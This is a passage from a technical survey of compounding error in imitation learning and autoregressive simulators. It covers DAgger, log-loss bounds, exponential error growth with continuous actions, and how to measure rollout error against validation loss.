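where $\epsilon'$ is the learner's mistake rate in the states that the learner itself reaches. The proof starts with a run that the expert controls throughout and lets the learner control one more step at a time. Each change adds at most $u$ times the chance of a mistake at that step, and after $T$ changes the learner controls the whole run.

This looks like linear growth, but $\epsilon'$ is not the validation loss. Suppose the bad road at the junction had an exit at every step, so an expert who strayed onto it would return immediately. Now $u$ is about 1, yet the cloned policy still loses 10 units, because its training data contains no examples of taking an exit and it has not learned to recover. Its mistake rate is 0.001 in the expert's states and 0.1 in its own.

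DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' way of teaching it. The expert drives first, and the developer trains a policy on the recordings. Then the learned policy drives while the expert, without touching the wheel, notes what the right action would have been in each state. The developer adds these corrected states to the old data, trains a new policy on everything, and lets that one drive next. (In a variant, the expert keeps control for a shrinking fraction of the time, so that early policies don't fill the dataset with situations that later ones never meet.)

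The guarantee relies on a result from online learning. Under the right conditions, a learner that retrains on all past data does almost as well, averaged over the rounds, as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Each round of DAgger tests the current policy on states that policy produces, so at least one of the policies must do well on its own states. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, some policy has an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the loss of the best single policy on all the states collected in $N$ rounds.

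The theorem does not guarantee that $\epsilon_N$ is small. If no policy of the chosen type can copy the expert in all those states, DAgger will fail too, though the developer will be able to see the problem from the high training error. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which rules out neural networks. Bagnell reports that the method works remarkably well even when the proof's conditions don't hold.

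Bagnell's main illustration is a driving game in which a linear function turns the screen image into a steering angle. The cloned policy's error on held-out images was close to its training error, so it was not overfitting. It still failed three or four times per lap, however much of the expert's own driving it was trained on. With the same number of expert examples, DAgger soon reduced the failures to nearly zero. In a harder test, a controller learned to fly a small aircraft between forest trees almost as well as a human pilot. It typically crashed by dodging a tree, losing sight of it and then hitting it sideways while avoiding the next one. More corrections could not fix this because the controller had no memory.

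### Log loss adds up exactly

Language models train on log loss, $-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which has a property that counts of mistakes lack. Let $P$ be the true distribution of texts of $T$ words and $Q$ the distribution of texts that the model writes when it draws each word from its own probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far $Q$ is from $P$:

$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_T)}{Q(x_1,\dots,x_T)}\right].$$

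Both probabilities are products of one-word probabilities, and the logarithm turns products into sums:

$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\log\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right].$$

Each term on the right is the model's excess loss at one position, meaning its log loss minus the lowest log loss any model could achieve there. The averages are over true text, so these are teacher-forced losses. The left side compares whole texts, including those the model writes from its own words. The divergence between whole sequences equals the excess loss per word times the number of words, with no amplification factor or extra term for exposure bias.

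The same identity holds for a policy. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for the expert and the learner, so they cancel in the ratio and leave only the action probabilities.

If the excess loss is 0.001 nats per word, the divergence $D$ over 1,000 words is 1 nat. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms.) If all true texts have some property, such as being grammatical, and the model's texts have it with probability $q$, then $D$ must be at least $-\log q$, so $q$ is at least $e^{-D}$.

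| Length in words | Divergence in nats | Smallest possible share of the model's texts that have the property |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

The last column falls exponentially with length, as does the chance of a run without mistakes, $(1-\epsilon)^T$, in the familiar argument that language models with constant accuracy must fail at long tasks. But the column gives only a lower bound. A model could have a divergence of 10 nats because it uses commas a little too often, and still write grammatical texts every time.

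The lower bound can also be attained at 1 nat. A model has this divergence if it starts 63% of its texts with a word that no real text starts with, continues those texts with nonsense, and is otherwise perfect. As in the junction example, almost nothing in the validation data concerns what follows the false start. The identity limits how often the model strays from text that people would write, but not how badly it does afterwards.

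Developers don't observe the excess loss separately. A validation loss of 2.001 nats per word could be 2 nats of unpredictability in the language plus 0.001 of excess, or 1.5 plus 0.501, and in the second case the model is far worse over a page. The identity applies only to text sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities after prompts like those in the validation data. It doesn't cover text produced by always choosing the most probable word, for example, because that changes the distribution of texts.

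### Why a longer horizon need not hurt

The quadratic bound takes $\epsilon$ as given. In practice, $\epsilon$ depends on the amount of training data, and long demonstrations contain more data than short ones. The bound doesn't show how much this extra data reduces the error.

For example, a developer might start with one million deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's, and use 1,000 complete demonstrations to discard every policy that disagrees with any recorded action. A policy that would leave the expert's path in a fraction $p$ of runs survives one demonstration with probability $1-p$, and all 1,000 with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is less than $e^{-1000p}$. There are fewer than a million such policies, so the chance that any policy with $p$ above 1.9% survives is less than 1%.

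This calculation does not depend on the length of the runs. At any length, the surviving policies almost certainly stay on the expert's path in at least 98.1% of runs. If a run either succeeds or fails, the success rate therefore falls by at most 1.9 percentage points. If each step can add up to 1 unit of loss, the total loss is at most $0.019\,T$, which is linear in $T$. The quadratic bound gives the same result when each run that leaves the path contains one disagreement with the expert, because the mistake rate per step is then $0.019/T$, and multiplying it by $T^2$ gives $0.019\,T$.

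Foster, Block and Misra proved a much more general version in 2024, for policies that choose at random and for infinitely large classes of policies, on the condition that the learner minimises log loss. They also reported supporting experiments on standard control tasks and text generation. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) summarises the result as showing that a longer horizon may do no harm. Foster, Block and Misra also showed that, without further assumptions about the class of policies, asking the expert for corrections, as DAgger does, cannot improve on log-loss training from recordings, even in benign environments.

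This kind of guarantee assumes that the class contains the expert's policy and that the same policy acts at every step. If a separate policy were trained for each step, the number of combinations in the class would grow exponentially with $T$, and a factor of $T$ would return to the bound.

Log loss can reveal large differences between models that a count of mistakes hides. Suppose the right word is certain at every position, and one model gives it a probability of 0.51 while another gives it 0.99. Both rank the right word first every time, so neither makes a wrong first choice. But when the models draw 100 words from their own probabilities, the more confident one gets them all right 37% of the time and the other practically never does. Their log losses are 0.01 and 0.67 nats per word, respectively. Log loss also matters when the expert varies. If the expert turns left 60% of the time and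 right 40%, a model that always turns left makes the fewest mistakes but copies the expert poorly, whereas only a model with the correct probabilities minimises log loss.

Experts who act at random are harder to imitate. Suppose the expert starts by choosing with equal probability between two routes, one of which costs 1 unit more. From 1,000 demonstrations, a learner will typically estimate the probability with an error of about 0.016, so its expected cost differs from the expert's by about 0.016 units. This error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so four times the data only halves it, whereas the bound for the list of deterministic policies is inversely proportional to the number itself. The length of the run again makes no difference.

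### When no available model is right

Real models never match their data exactly, and Bagnell considers it far too strict to assume that they could. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) examines what happens without this assumption.

 This is the situation in which the horizon comes back, as a small example shows.

Suppose every document has 1,000 words and opens with the same word, and one document in a thousand is garbled. Model A predicts normal documents perfectly but treats garbled ones as normal. Its excess loss is 1 nat per word on garbled documents, which averages to about 1 nat per document overall. Model B predicts both kinds perfectly, except that it gives the opening word a probability of only 0.41. Its excess loss is $-\log 0.41 = 0.89$ nats per document, so B has the lower validation loss. But when the models generate text, 59% of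 B's documents start with a wrong word, while A's only error is that it never produces the garbled 0.1%.

A developer who chooses between these two models by log loss will pick the one whose texts are wrong about 590 times as often. With documents of 100 words, A's penalty would be about a tenth as large, and a model with lower log loss than A could get at most about 9% of its openings wrong. This limit rises with document length because log loss penalizes A for every word of a rare document it cannot represent.

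*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* gives a general limit of the same order, with error that can exceed that of the best available model by a factor proportional to the horizon. The paper suggests that some improvement on the usual training objective may be possible, but that there is little hope of any efficient algorithm doing substantially better in the worst case. It leaves open whether an algorithm that can query the expert could escape the limit, and whether this way of measuring a model's shortcomings is meaningful for language model pre-training.

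In the driving game, the model is a linear function of the screen image, which can hardly reproduce human steering in every situation. The horizon-free guarantee and the result that corrections bring no general benefit therefore do not apply to it. This is probably why DAgger helped so much when more recordings did not.

### Continuous actions and exponential growth

A steering wheel or a robot joint can take any value in a range, so a learner will almost never match the expert's value exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1. From $n$ noiseless examples, a learner can reduce its average error to about $1/n$, but its 0-1 loss stays at 1 because it is almost always slightly off at a new point. The first mistake then comes at the first step of every run, and the bound $T^2\epsilon$ is too loose to be useful. The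 analysis again has to track the size of the error and how it grows.

It can grow exponentially even in a system that looks safe. Simchowitz and colleagues consider systems in which the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. The expert is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state. The learner's policy is smooth too, and may add random noise as long as the noise doesn't depend on the state. They construct a family of such problems in which some learner can bring the error on the expert's states down to about $\epsilon_n$, a number that shrinks as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. For any learner of this smooth kind, at least one problem in the family has a closed-loop cost of at least a constant times

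$$\min\{\,1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\ c\,\},$$

where the cap $c$ depends on how smooth the policy is. With $\epsilon_n = 0.001$, the growing term reaches 1 after 142 steps. The theorem holds for every algorithm that learns from the demonstrations alone, even one that knows the cost function.

The proof relies on two systems that no learner can tell apart. Each has two variables and follows $x_{t+1} = A x_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the action. At one of the settings the proof allows, the matrices are

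$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.75 \\ -0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.875 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both systems settle to zero when no action is applied. In the demonstrations near zero, the first variable is always 0, and the expert in both systems takes the action $(-0.75y,\ 0)$ when the second variable is $y$. These demonstrations are identical for the two systems, and they never show what the expert would do if the first variable were not 0.

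A smooth learner that copies the expert must still respond to the first variable with some slope $a$. Each step multiplies an error in that variable by $1.5 + a$ in system 1 and by $-0.875 + a$ in system 2. The error shrinks in system 1 only if $a$ is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in system 2 only if $a$ is between −0.125 and 1.875. These ranges don't overlap, so no single slope shrinks the error in both systems. The best compromise, $a = -0.3125$, makes errors grow by a factor of 1.19 per step in either system, or about 240 over 32 steps.

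The first error comes from runs that start in another region, where the expert's action is a complicated function that the learner can only approximate. The remaining error pushes the first variable away from 0.

Doing nothing would have been safe, because System 1 damps its errors through the link between its two variables. The expert's action $-0.75y$ cancels part of that link. The expert can do this safely because it also corrects the first variable. A learner that copies only the visible half of the expert's behaviour removes the damping without reliably replacing it.

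### Why these results are compatible

Rounding steering angles to a fixed set of values would make the problem discrete, so the results for log loss would apply. But the rounding error would remain, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that it can grow exponentially like any other error. A finer grid reduces the rounding error but makes exact agreement with the expert harder to learn. The horizon-free guarantee requires whole runs to match the expert's exactly with high probability, which is reasonable to expect for words or chess moves but impossible for a continuous quantity such as motor torque.

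The theorem also allows for continuous policies that work well. If the learned policy and the system together damp disturbances, the closed-loop cost is at most a fixed multiple of the error on the expert's states, at any horizon. This is the case $L < 1$ of the basic recurrence. A developer who knew the system's dynamics could keep only policies with this property, so the impossibility result depends on the developer not knowing which system the policy will control. The result concerns the hardest problems in a family and does not estimate how many real robots face such problems.

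### Spread-out data, randomness and action chunks

The most direct remedy is to vary the demonstrations. If the expert's states in the two-system example had included small values of the first variable, the recordings would have shown the right response to them. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the expert's states spread smoothly in every direction, ordinary behaviour cloning has a closed-loop cost of at most its error on the expert's states times a factor that grows linearly with the horizon. Adding random disturbances while the expert demonstrates can produce such data. The result assumes that the expert stabilises the system, which may be unstable on its own.

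Other remedies change the policy. A one-variable example, $x_{t+1} = \pm 1.1\,x_t + u_t$ with an unknown but fixed sign, shows why they can help. For one of the signs, any smooth deterministic response makes errors grow by a factor of at least 1.1 per step, so a starting error of 0.001 reaches about 14 after 100 steps. Now suppose the policy picks $u_t = +1.1\,x_t$ or $u_t = -1.1\,x_t$ at random with equal probability at each step. One choice cancels the error and the other multiplies it by 2.2. The average error still grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, but almost all of that average comes from very rare runs. If the cost of an error cannot exceed 1, the expected cost never rises above about 0.002.

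A policy that alternates between the two responses, or one that infers the sign from the result of its last action, does even better and reaches zero within two steps. Both need a clock or a memory in addition to the current state.

Diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, can have the same state-dependent randomness as the coin toss. Robotics researchers usually justify using them by saying that a policy must be able to copy experts who solve a task in several ways. The theory suggests that they may help even when the expert always acts the same way.

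In action chunking, another common technique, the policy reads the state once, plans several actions, and carries them all out before reading the state again. In the two-system example, suppose the planned actions copy the expert's response to the second variable and ignore the first. The system's own dynamics then determine how an error in the first variable changes until the chunk ends. In system 1, the error grows to 1.58 times its original size after four steps, then shrinks to 0.90 times after eight and 0.17 times after sixteen. In system 2, it shrinks at every step, to 0.34 times after eight. A chunk of eight actions is therefore safe in both systems, but a chunk of four is too short for this simple plan.

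The benefit of chunking comes entirely from the system's stability. If errors grow when uncorrected, a long chunk only gives them more time to grow. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that for some unstable systems, no policy can be learned safely from narrow demonstrations, even if it uses memory, randomness or chunks. In that theorem, the error can double at every step until it reaches a cap, and a system with 43 variables is enough for the result to hold over a horizon of 100 steps.

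They tested several methods on a stable system built like the one in their main proof. The expert holds one variable at zero, and they measured failure by how far that variable strays. Ordinary behaviour cloning let the error build up strongly over time. A diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four and eight actions improved it further. Over long runs, random actions beat all the learned policies because the system damped their effects. They also tracked checkpoints from a single behaviour-cloning training run at a horizon of 32. As training went on, validation loss fell but closed-loop cost rose, so the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was one of the worst controllers.

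## How accumulated error is measured against validation loss

Simchowitz and colleagues measured both validation loss and closed-loop cost throughout training, which let them see the two moving in opposite directions. Developers can make the same comparison for any model that runs on its own outputs. For language models and agents, this usually means comparing accuracy on single steps with success on whole tasks. For simulators and weather models, much of the difficulty is finding an error measure that is still meaningful after a hundred prediction steps. Several common measures give a blurred forecast a better score than a realistic one.

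### Rolling out from held-out data

The developer first sets aside some whole trajectories for validation and others for testing. Splitting a simulation frame by frame would not work, because a test frame would sit between two training frames almost identical to it. In *When Do Autoregressive Sequence Models Forecast Physical Wavefields?*, Esmail, Russell and colleagues (2026) divided about 7.8 million simulated earthquakes so that each appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets.

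To interpret a model's error, readers need to know which data it was trained on. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) compares a published checkpoint with a model that the auditors trained on eight recordings and tested on two more. The auditors' model had a one-step error of 0.075 on the eight training recordings and 0.12 on the two held-out ones. The published checkpoint's error was 0.083 on the same eight and 0.085 on the same two. The checkpoint may have been trained on all ten recordings or on none of them, so the auditors do not call its error held-out.

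Each rollout starts from true data and receives none afterwards. In *Mesh-Native Tokenisation* (2026), which adapts pretrained simulators to irregular meshes, the model starts with six true frames, predicts the next one, adds it to its input and drops the oldest. After six predictions, the input contains only the model's output. The statistics that normalise the input also come from the current frames, because fixed statistics computed from the true future would leak information.

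The developer then records the error $e_t^{(i)}$ at every prediction step $t$ for each starting point $i$, and averages over the $M$ starting points:

$$E_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} e_t^{(i)} .$$

The resulting error curve usually rises, but not always. In *Model synthesis and identifiability analysis of stiff chemical reaction systems*, Dey, Tong and colleagues (2026) found a spike in error at the first prediction step for two of their chemical systems. All the reactions started from the same concentrations, so the network could hardly distinguish them until they had diverged a little. Their network also produces 50 time points per call, so its "single-step" validation error is already an average over 50 points. When models cover different amounts of time per prediction step, their errors are comparable only at the same physical time.

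### Plotting one error against the other

For each value of $k$, the developer draws a scatter plot in which each dot is one set of weights. The horizontal axis is the k-step validation loss and the vertical axis is the recursive test error at the full horizon. If the dots rise from left to right, lower validation loss goes with better rollouts, and Spearman's rho measures how consistently. The two errors should come from different trajectories. Otherwise, a model that happens to fit the shared trajectories well will have low error on both axes.

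When the dots are checkpoints of one training run, the plot helps in deciding when to stop training, but a high rho can be misleading. Suppose a run saves 20 checkpoints and validation loss falls throughout. Rollout error falls up to the eleventh checkpoint, then rises slowly but stays below its level at the tenth. Rho over all 20 checkpoints is 0.75, mostly because validation loss and rollout error both fall early in training. Over the last ten it is −1, and the final checkpoint, which has the lowest validation loss, has a higher rollout error than any of the nine before it.

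When the dots are separately trained models, the plot helps with choosing an architecture or a training method. Such models can differ in how strongly they amplify errors for reasons unrelated to training time. *Conservative Discrete Structure Stabilizes Autoregressive Rollouts* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2026) compared a network that predicts the next state of a plasma directly with a model built around a conventional solver that conserves charge. The model with the solver had the lower rollout error in 60 of 64 configurations, but the lower one-step error in only 19. The test data came from almost the same solver, which gave that model an advantage. One-step error was a poor guide for choosing between the two designs, but it might still have been a good guide for choosing the best checkpoint of either one.

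Comparing models also requires several training runs of each, since two runs of the same recipe differ by chance. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) reports a single run per selected configuration and acknowledges that some of the smaller differences may come from the random seed.

Prediction steps and training steps are easy to confuse in these plots. *HERO* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved checkpoints of a simulator at training steps 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 and rolled each one out for 200 prediction steps from the same test states. Some checkpoints stayed close to the final model over the first prediction steps but became much less accurate later in the rollout. Error usually falls with more training steps and rises with more prediction steps, so a label such as "error at step 200" is ambiguous unless it specifies the kind of step.

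### Measures of error and what they miss

Mean squared error depends on units. If a model predicts air pressure in pascals and wind in metres per second, the pressure errors are numerically so much larger that they make up almost the whole score.

Relative error divides by the size of the true field:

$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_j (\hat u_j - u_j)^2}{\sum_j u_j^2}} ,$$

where $j$ runs over the points of the grid. Koehler, Westermann and colleagues (2024), in *APEBench*, a benchmark covering 46 kinds of physical dynamics, use this measure because it stays comparable when a signal fades over time. It is too lenient for quantities with a large constant part. If pressure is around 1,000 units and varies by 10, a forecast of exactly 1,000 everywhere has a relative error of 0.01.

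*Lost in Latent Space* (2025) uses variance-normalised error for this reason. It divides by the variation of the true field around its mean $\bar u$:

$$\text{VRMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\langle(\hat u - u)^2\rangle}{\langle(u-\bar u)^2\rangle}} ,$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over the grid. The flat pressure forecast now scores 1. In practice, the denominator also includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. That doesn't help much when the true field is nearly uniform, such as dye that has almost finished mixing into water, and a trivial error can then produce an enormous score. Definitions also differ. *The Well* (2024), a large collection of physics simulations, takes the variance over space within each frame, while the comparison of baselines on the same data describes a variance over space and time together. A score of 1 therefore corresponds to a different trivial forecast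 in each case.

All three measures compare values point by point, which makes them hard to interpret for waves. If a model reproduces a sine wave perfectly except that it falls one degree further behind at each prediction step, the relative error is $2\sin(\varphi/2)$ for a lag of $\varphi$. The error is 0.017 after one step, 1 after 60 steps, the same as for a flat line, and 2 after 180 steps, when the predicted wave is upside down. After 360 steps it is back to zero, although the prediction is a full cycle behind. Esmail and colleagues found that this kind of drift was typical of their long seismogram forecasts.

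Another approach is to measure how long a forecast stays good, as the first prediction step at which the error exceeds a tolerance $\theta$:

$$\tau_\theta = \min\{t : e_t > \theta\} .$$

Another measure is the time until the correlation with the truth drops below a threshold. Both measures are easy to understand, but they ignore everything after the crossing, so a rollout whose error levels off just above the tolerance gets the same score as one that crosses at the same time and whose error keeps growing. Correlation also ignores amplitude, so a forecast that doubles the height of every wave still has a correlation of 1. Some rollouts may not cross the threshold before the test ends, and counting them as crossing at the last step makes the best models look worse than they are.

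A very loose threshold tests only for stability. *Defining error accumulation in ML atmospheric simulators* (Parthipan, Anand and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that counts a trajectory as stable if it stays within seven times the range of the training data, so a model that repeated its first prediction at every later step would pass.

APEBench reduces the whole curve to one number by taking the geometric mean of the relative error over the first $T$ prediction steps, normally 100:

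$$\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log E_t\Big) .$$

With this average, Koehler and colleagues don't need to choose an upper limit for errors that grow beyond 1. But very small early errors can offset very large late ones. A model with an error of 0.1 at every step scores 0.1, and so does one with an error of 0.01 for 50 steps and 1 for the next 50. A model with an error of 0.01 for 90 steps and a million for the last ten scores 0.063, which is better than either.

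Zhang and colleagues say that chaotic systems need a separate evaluation of long-run statistics, such as the average state, the variability, or the power spectrum, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each spatial scale. *The Well* includes a spectral error for separate bands of scales, where a score of 1 or more means that predicting no variation in that band would have been better. But a power spectrum doesn't show where or when anything happens. Turning a seismogram upside down leaves its power spectrum unchanged, and Esmail and colleagues found such inverted stretches among their worst forecasts. A model could also have perfect long-run statistics and no forecasting skill.

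### How saturation misleads

A forecast of the long-run mean has a variance-normalised error of about 1, while a realistic but unrelated field has an error of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. *Forecast error growth* (2024) explains that once all skill is gone, no forecast has a lower expected error than the long-run mean. A model can therefore improve its long-range score by blurring its forecasts towards the mean.

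The problem starts well before the forecast loses all its skill. If a forecast has the right mean and variance and a correlation of $\rho$ with the truth, its variance-normalised error is

$$\sqrt{2(1-\rho)} .$$

Root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the true values reaches 1 when the correlation between forecast and truth is still 0.5, if the forecast varies as much as the truth. Halving every departure from the mean in that forecast lowers this error to 0.87, although it adds no information and leaves storms or vortices half as strong as they should be.

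Averaging several forecasts has a similar effect. *Spread/Error relationship and spatial error structure of precipitation ensemble nowcasting* (2026) points out that the squared difference between one forecast and the average of a set levels off at half the squared difference between two members. The average of three unrelated but realistic fields would score 1.15, so a model that outputs averages has an advantage over one that outputs single forecasts.

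The values 1 and 1.41 also apply only if the system has no permanent spatial pattern. The slow wake behind a cylinder in a stream, for example, is always in the same place. If a fixed pattern like this accounts for half the spatial variance, two unrelated states differ only in the other half, and the error levels off at 1.0 instead of 1.41. Always predicting the time-averaged flow then gives an error of 0.71, so an error below 1 is not evidence of skill in such a system.

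One way to judge accumulated error is to compare the model with trivial forecasts on the same data. *Prediction Beyond the Medium Range with an Atmosphere-Ocean Model* (2024) counts a forecast as useful only while its error is lower than that of both the long-run average and persistence, which assumes that nothing changes.

Parthipan and colleagues try to separate the errors a better model could avoid from those due to chaos or hidden variables. They train a second model that uses direct prediction, and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rollouts' distribution and that model's. For a Lorenz system, the divergence was large at prediction steps 26 and 93 but small after about 200, when neither model could predict anything specific. The rollout model could therefore be improved only at the shorter range. However, the measure depends on a good reference. In another example, a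 crude reference that always gave the long-run distribution made the rollouts look worst over the first few steps, when they were more precise than the reference.

### The amplification ratio G

Park, Koric and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, compare each simulator's error over a long window with its error over a short one:

$$G = \frac{E(\text{full window})}{E(\text{short window})} .$$

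For most of the datasets, the short window covers frames 10 to 20 and the full window covers frames 10 to 100. Both errors come from the same checkpoint and rollouts, so differences between training runs don't affect their ratio.

$G$ can be large even when existing errors don't grow, so it doesn't measure the amplification $L$ of the basic recurrence. Suppose $L = 1$ and the model adds the same error at every prediction step, so that the total error grows linearly from 1 unit at the first step to 91 at the last. The average error is 6 units over the first 11 steps and 46 over all 91, so $G$ is 7.7. $G$ also understates the growth from beginning to end, which is a factor of 91 here.

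The ratio $G$ penalizes accurate models. If the error levels off at 1.41, a model that starts at 0.01 can reach a $G$ of almost 141, but one that starts at 0.7 cannot get much above 2. A $G$ near 1 may mean only that the model was inaccurate from the start, as with one network in the benchmark that was already worse than a flat forecast over the short window. Park and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both absolute errors alongside the ratio.

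### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. At every prediction step, each model multiplies its existing error by a fixed factor (1.04 for A, 1 for B and 0.95 for C) and adds a constant error. As elsewhere, the losses are squared errors, but the final error is not squared.

| Invented model | One-step loss | 10-step loss | 100-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00010 (best) | 0.0144 | 12.4 (worst) |
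| B | 0.00012 | 0.0121 (best) | 1.1 |
| C | 0.00026 (worst) | 0.0165 (worst) | 0.32 (best) |

Extending the loss from one step to ten correctly ranks B ahead of A, but still ranks C, the best long-range model, last. C overtakes A at step 12 and B at step 17, so a 20-step loss would have ranked all three correctly.

The ranking of real models can also change with the number of prediction steps. Koehler and colleagues trained several versions of a two-weight model of a moving wave. At ten prediction steps, the version trained on 20-step rollouts had a relative error of 0.310, compared with 0.336 for the version trained on 50-step rollouts. At 50 prediction steps, the version trained on 20-step rollouts had the higher error, 0.99 compared with 0.73.

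### The cost of a large k

Computing time is one reason not to always validate over the full horizon, even if a longer horizon is more informative. In *Uncertainty-Aware Crack Growth Forecasting via Conditional Denoising Diffusion Models for Phase-Field Fracture* (2026), rolling out 20 trajectories for 50 steps took about 3.5 hours on a GPU, with three samples drawn from a diffusion model at every step. A one-step test from the same starting points would take about four minutes. Repeating the full test for 100 checkpoints would take about two weeks.

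Longer rollouts also leave fewer windows to average over. Four of the datasets in *Beyond Local Accuracy* have ten test trajectories of 101 frames each, which give 1,000 one-step predictions but only 100 non-overlapping windows of ten steps and ten of 100 steps. Starting a new rollout at every frame produces more windows, but they overlap, so their errors tend to be correlated. If the windows are independent and the standard deviation of their errors equals the mean, the standard error of the average is about 3% of the mean with 1,000 windows, 10% with 100 and 32% with ten. In practice, errors vary more over long windows because some starting states are much harder to predict from than others.

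Testing every model from the same starting points makes their errors easier to compare, because a difficult start then affects all of them. Esmail and colleagues used the same 10,000 randomly chosen test earthquakes for every version of their model, because rolling out the full test set would have taken too much computation. In the audit of the robot simulator, training on rollouts gave a lower error than teacher forcing after 368 prediction steps on all ten held-out recordings, although teacher forcing was better one step ahead. If the two methods were equally likely to do better on each recording, and the results were independent, the same method would do better on all ten with probability 1/512. The results aren't fully independent, because the models for different splits shared much of their training data, but the agreement is more convincing than a comparison of two averages would be.

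In a chaotic system, choosing the model with the lowest loss at a very long horizon $k$ mostly favors blurry predictions, and long-run statistics are a better basis for the choice. Park and colleagues suggest validating at several horizons rather than only at the longest, but they did not test whether this improves rollouts.

### Means, medians and rollouts that diverge

If 98 of 100 rollouts end with an error of 0.1 and two diverge to an error of a million, the mean error is about 20,000 and the median is 0.1. The mean shows almost nothing except that at least one rollout diverged, and it could be ten times larger if the test ran for a few more prediction steps. The median would still be 0.1 if 49 rollouts had diverged.

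Whether the typical error or the failure rate matters more depends on the use. Someone who can check each forecast and discard the bad ones may care most about the typical case, while a controller that runs unattended needs a low failure rate. Reporting the median and the share of rollouts above a stated limit covers both. Park and colleagues flag an error above ten as a catastrophic failure, but they apply that limit to the median over test trajectories, so four out of ten trajectories could exceed the limit without being flagged.

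APEBench takes the mean error over 30 test trajectories, then the geometric mean over prediction steps, then the median over networks trained from different random seeds. One diverging trajectory can ruin a network's score, but almost half the networks could diverge without much effect on the final median.

Averaging forecasts before measuring the error can hide divergence. Parthipan and colleagues illustrate this with a random walk, which adds independent noise to the state at every step. The individual simulations spread out without limit, but their average stays near the starting value. The true value in this example also stayed near the starting value, so the error of the average remained small.

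Some rollouts overflow and produce no finite value. Software that skips missing values would then average over only the remaining runs, and the error curve could fall just as the model starts to fail. *Learning coarse-step dynamics and internal mechanical response with graph networks* (2026) avoids this by treating the result for a prediction step as non-finite if any training run produces a non-finite value at that step.

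## Experiments that change how simulators and video models are trained

A plot of validation loss against rollout error can show that the two disagree but not why. Changing the training procedure gives better evidence. Suppose a developer trains one simulator only on true inputs and another partly on its own outputs. If the second has lower rollout error on test data but no better one-step loss, the improvement must come from how it handles wrong inputs. The natural explanation is that training on its own outputs reduced distribution shift by making such inputs more familiar. The second simulator may also amplify input errors less, and most training changes affect both distribution shift and amplification.

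### Four ways to train on imperfect inputs

The simplest method is noise injection. The developer adds random noise to the true input $x_t$ and keeps the true next state $x_{t+1}$ as the target, so the model learns to map slightly wrong states back onto the true sequence. For a model that is already fairly accurate and small noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each variable, the expected loss is approximately

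$$\lVert \hat f(x_t) - x_{t+1}\rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert J_{\hat f}(x_t)\rVert^2 .$$

The second term penalises every slope, including slopes that the real system has. (The version that Kang and colleagues analyse penalises only wrong slopes, but it needs the correct next state for each disturbed input.) For example, if a quantity never changes over time and has variance 1 across the dataset, the best linear model trained with noise of standard deviation 0.1 multiplies its input by 0.990. Its one-step squared error on clean inputs is only 0.0001, but after 100 steps its prediction has shrunk to 37% of the true value. A flexible network can often do better, because real states fill only a small part of the input space and the network can remove noise that leads outside that part without shrinking real variation.

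In scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed for captioning models, the model randomly receives either the true previous value or its own prediction at each position. The share of true values starts near 100% and falls during training. Huszár pointed out in 2015 that this procedure can lead to the wrong distribution even with unlimited data. In text, for example, suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally common, the training text contains "Los Angeles", and the model predicts "New" for the first word. The target for the next word is still "Angeles", so the update makes "New Angeles" more likely. The problem is milder for a deterministic simulator, because the true next state is still nearly the right target while the rollout is close to the truth.

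Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling introduced the pushforward trick in 2022. With a training rollout of five prediction steps, it works like this:

1. Start from a true state $x_t$ and apply the model four times, without storing what a gradient calculation would need.
2. Treat the result as a fixed input and apply the model once more.
3. Compare the output with the true state $x_{t+5}$, and update the weights through the last application only.

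This method is noise injection with the model's own accumulated error as the noise. It needs little more memory than one-step training. But no gradient reaches the first four applications of the model, so training can't adjust them to reduce the later error.

Full unrolled training keeps the whole chain. For $K$ prediction steps, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat f^{(k)}(x_t) - x_{t+k}\rVert^2 ,$$

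and the gradient of each later error flows back through all the earlier applications. Training can then accept a larger error now for a smaller one later, for instance by moving errors into directions that die out. Developers of weather models often finish training this way.

### A moving wave at equal computing time

The wave model of Koehler and colleagues has only two weights, so we can see exactly what unrolled training changes. The true wave moves three quarters of a grid cell per prediction step without changing shape. The model predicts each value as a weighted sum of the old values at that point and the point next to it. One-step training gives weights of 0.267 and 0.780, and training on 50-step rollouts gives 0.257 and 0.757.

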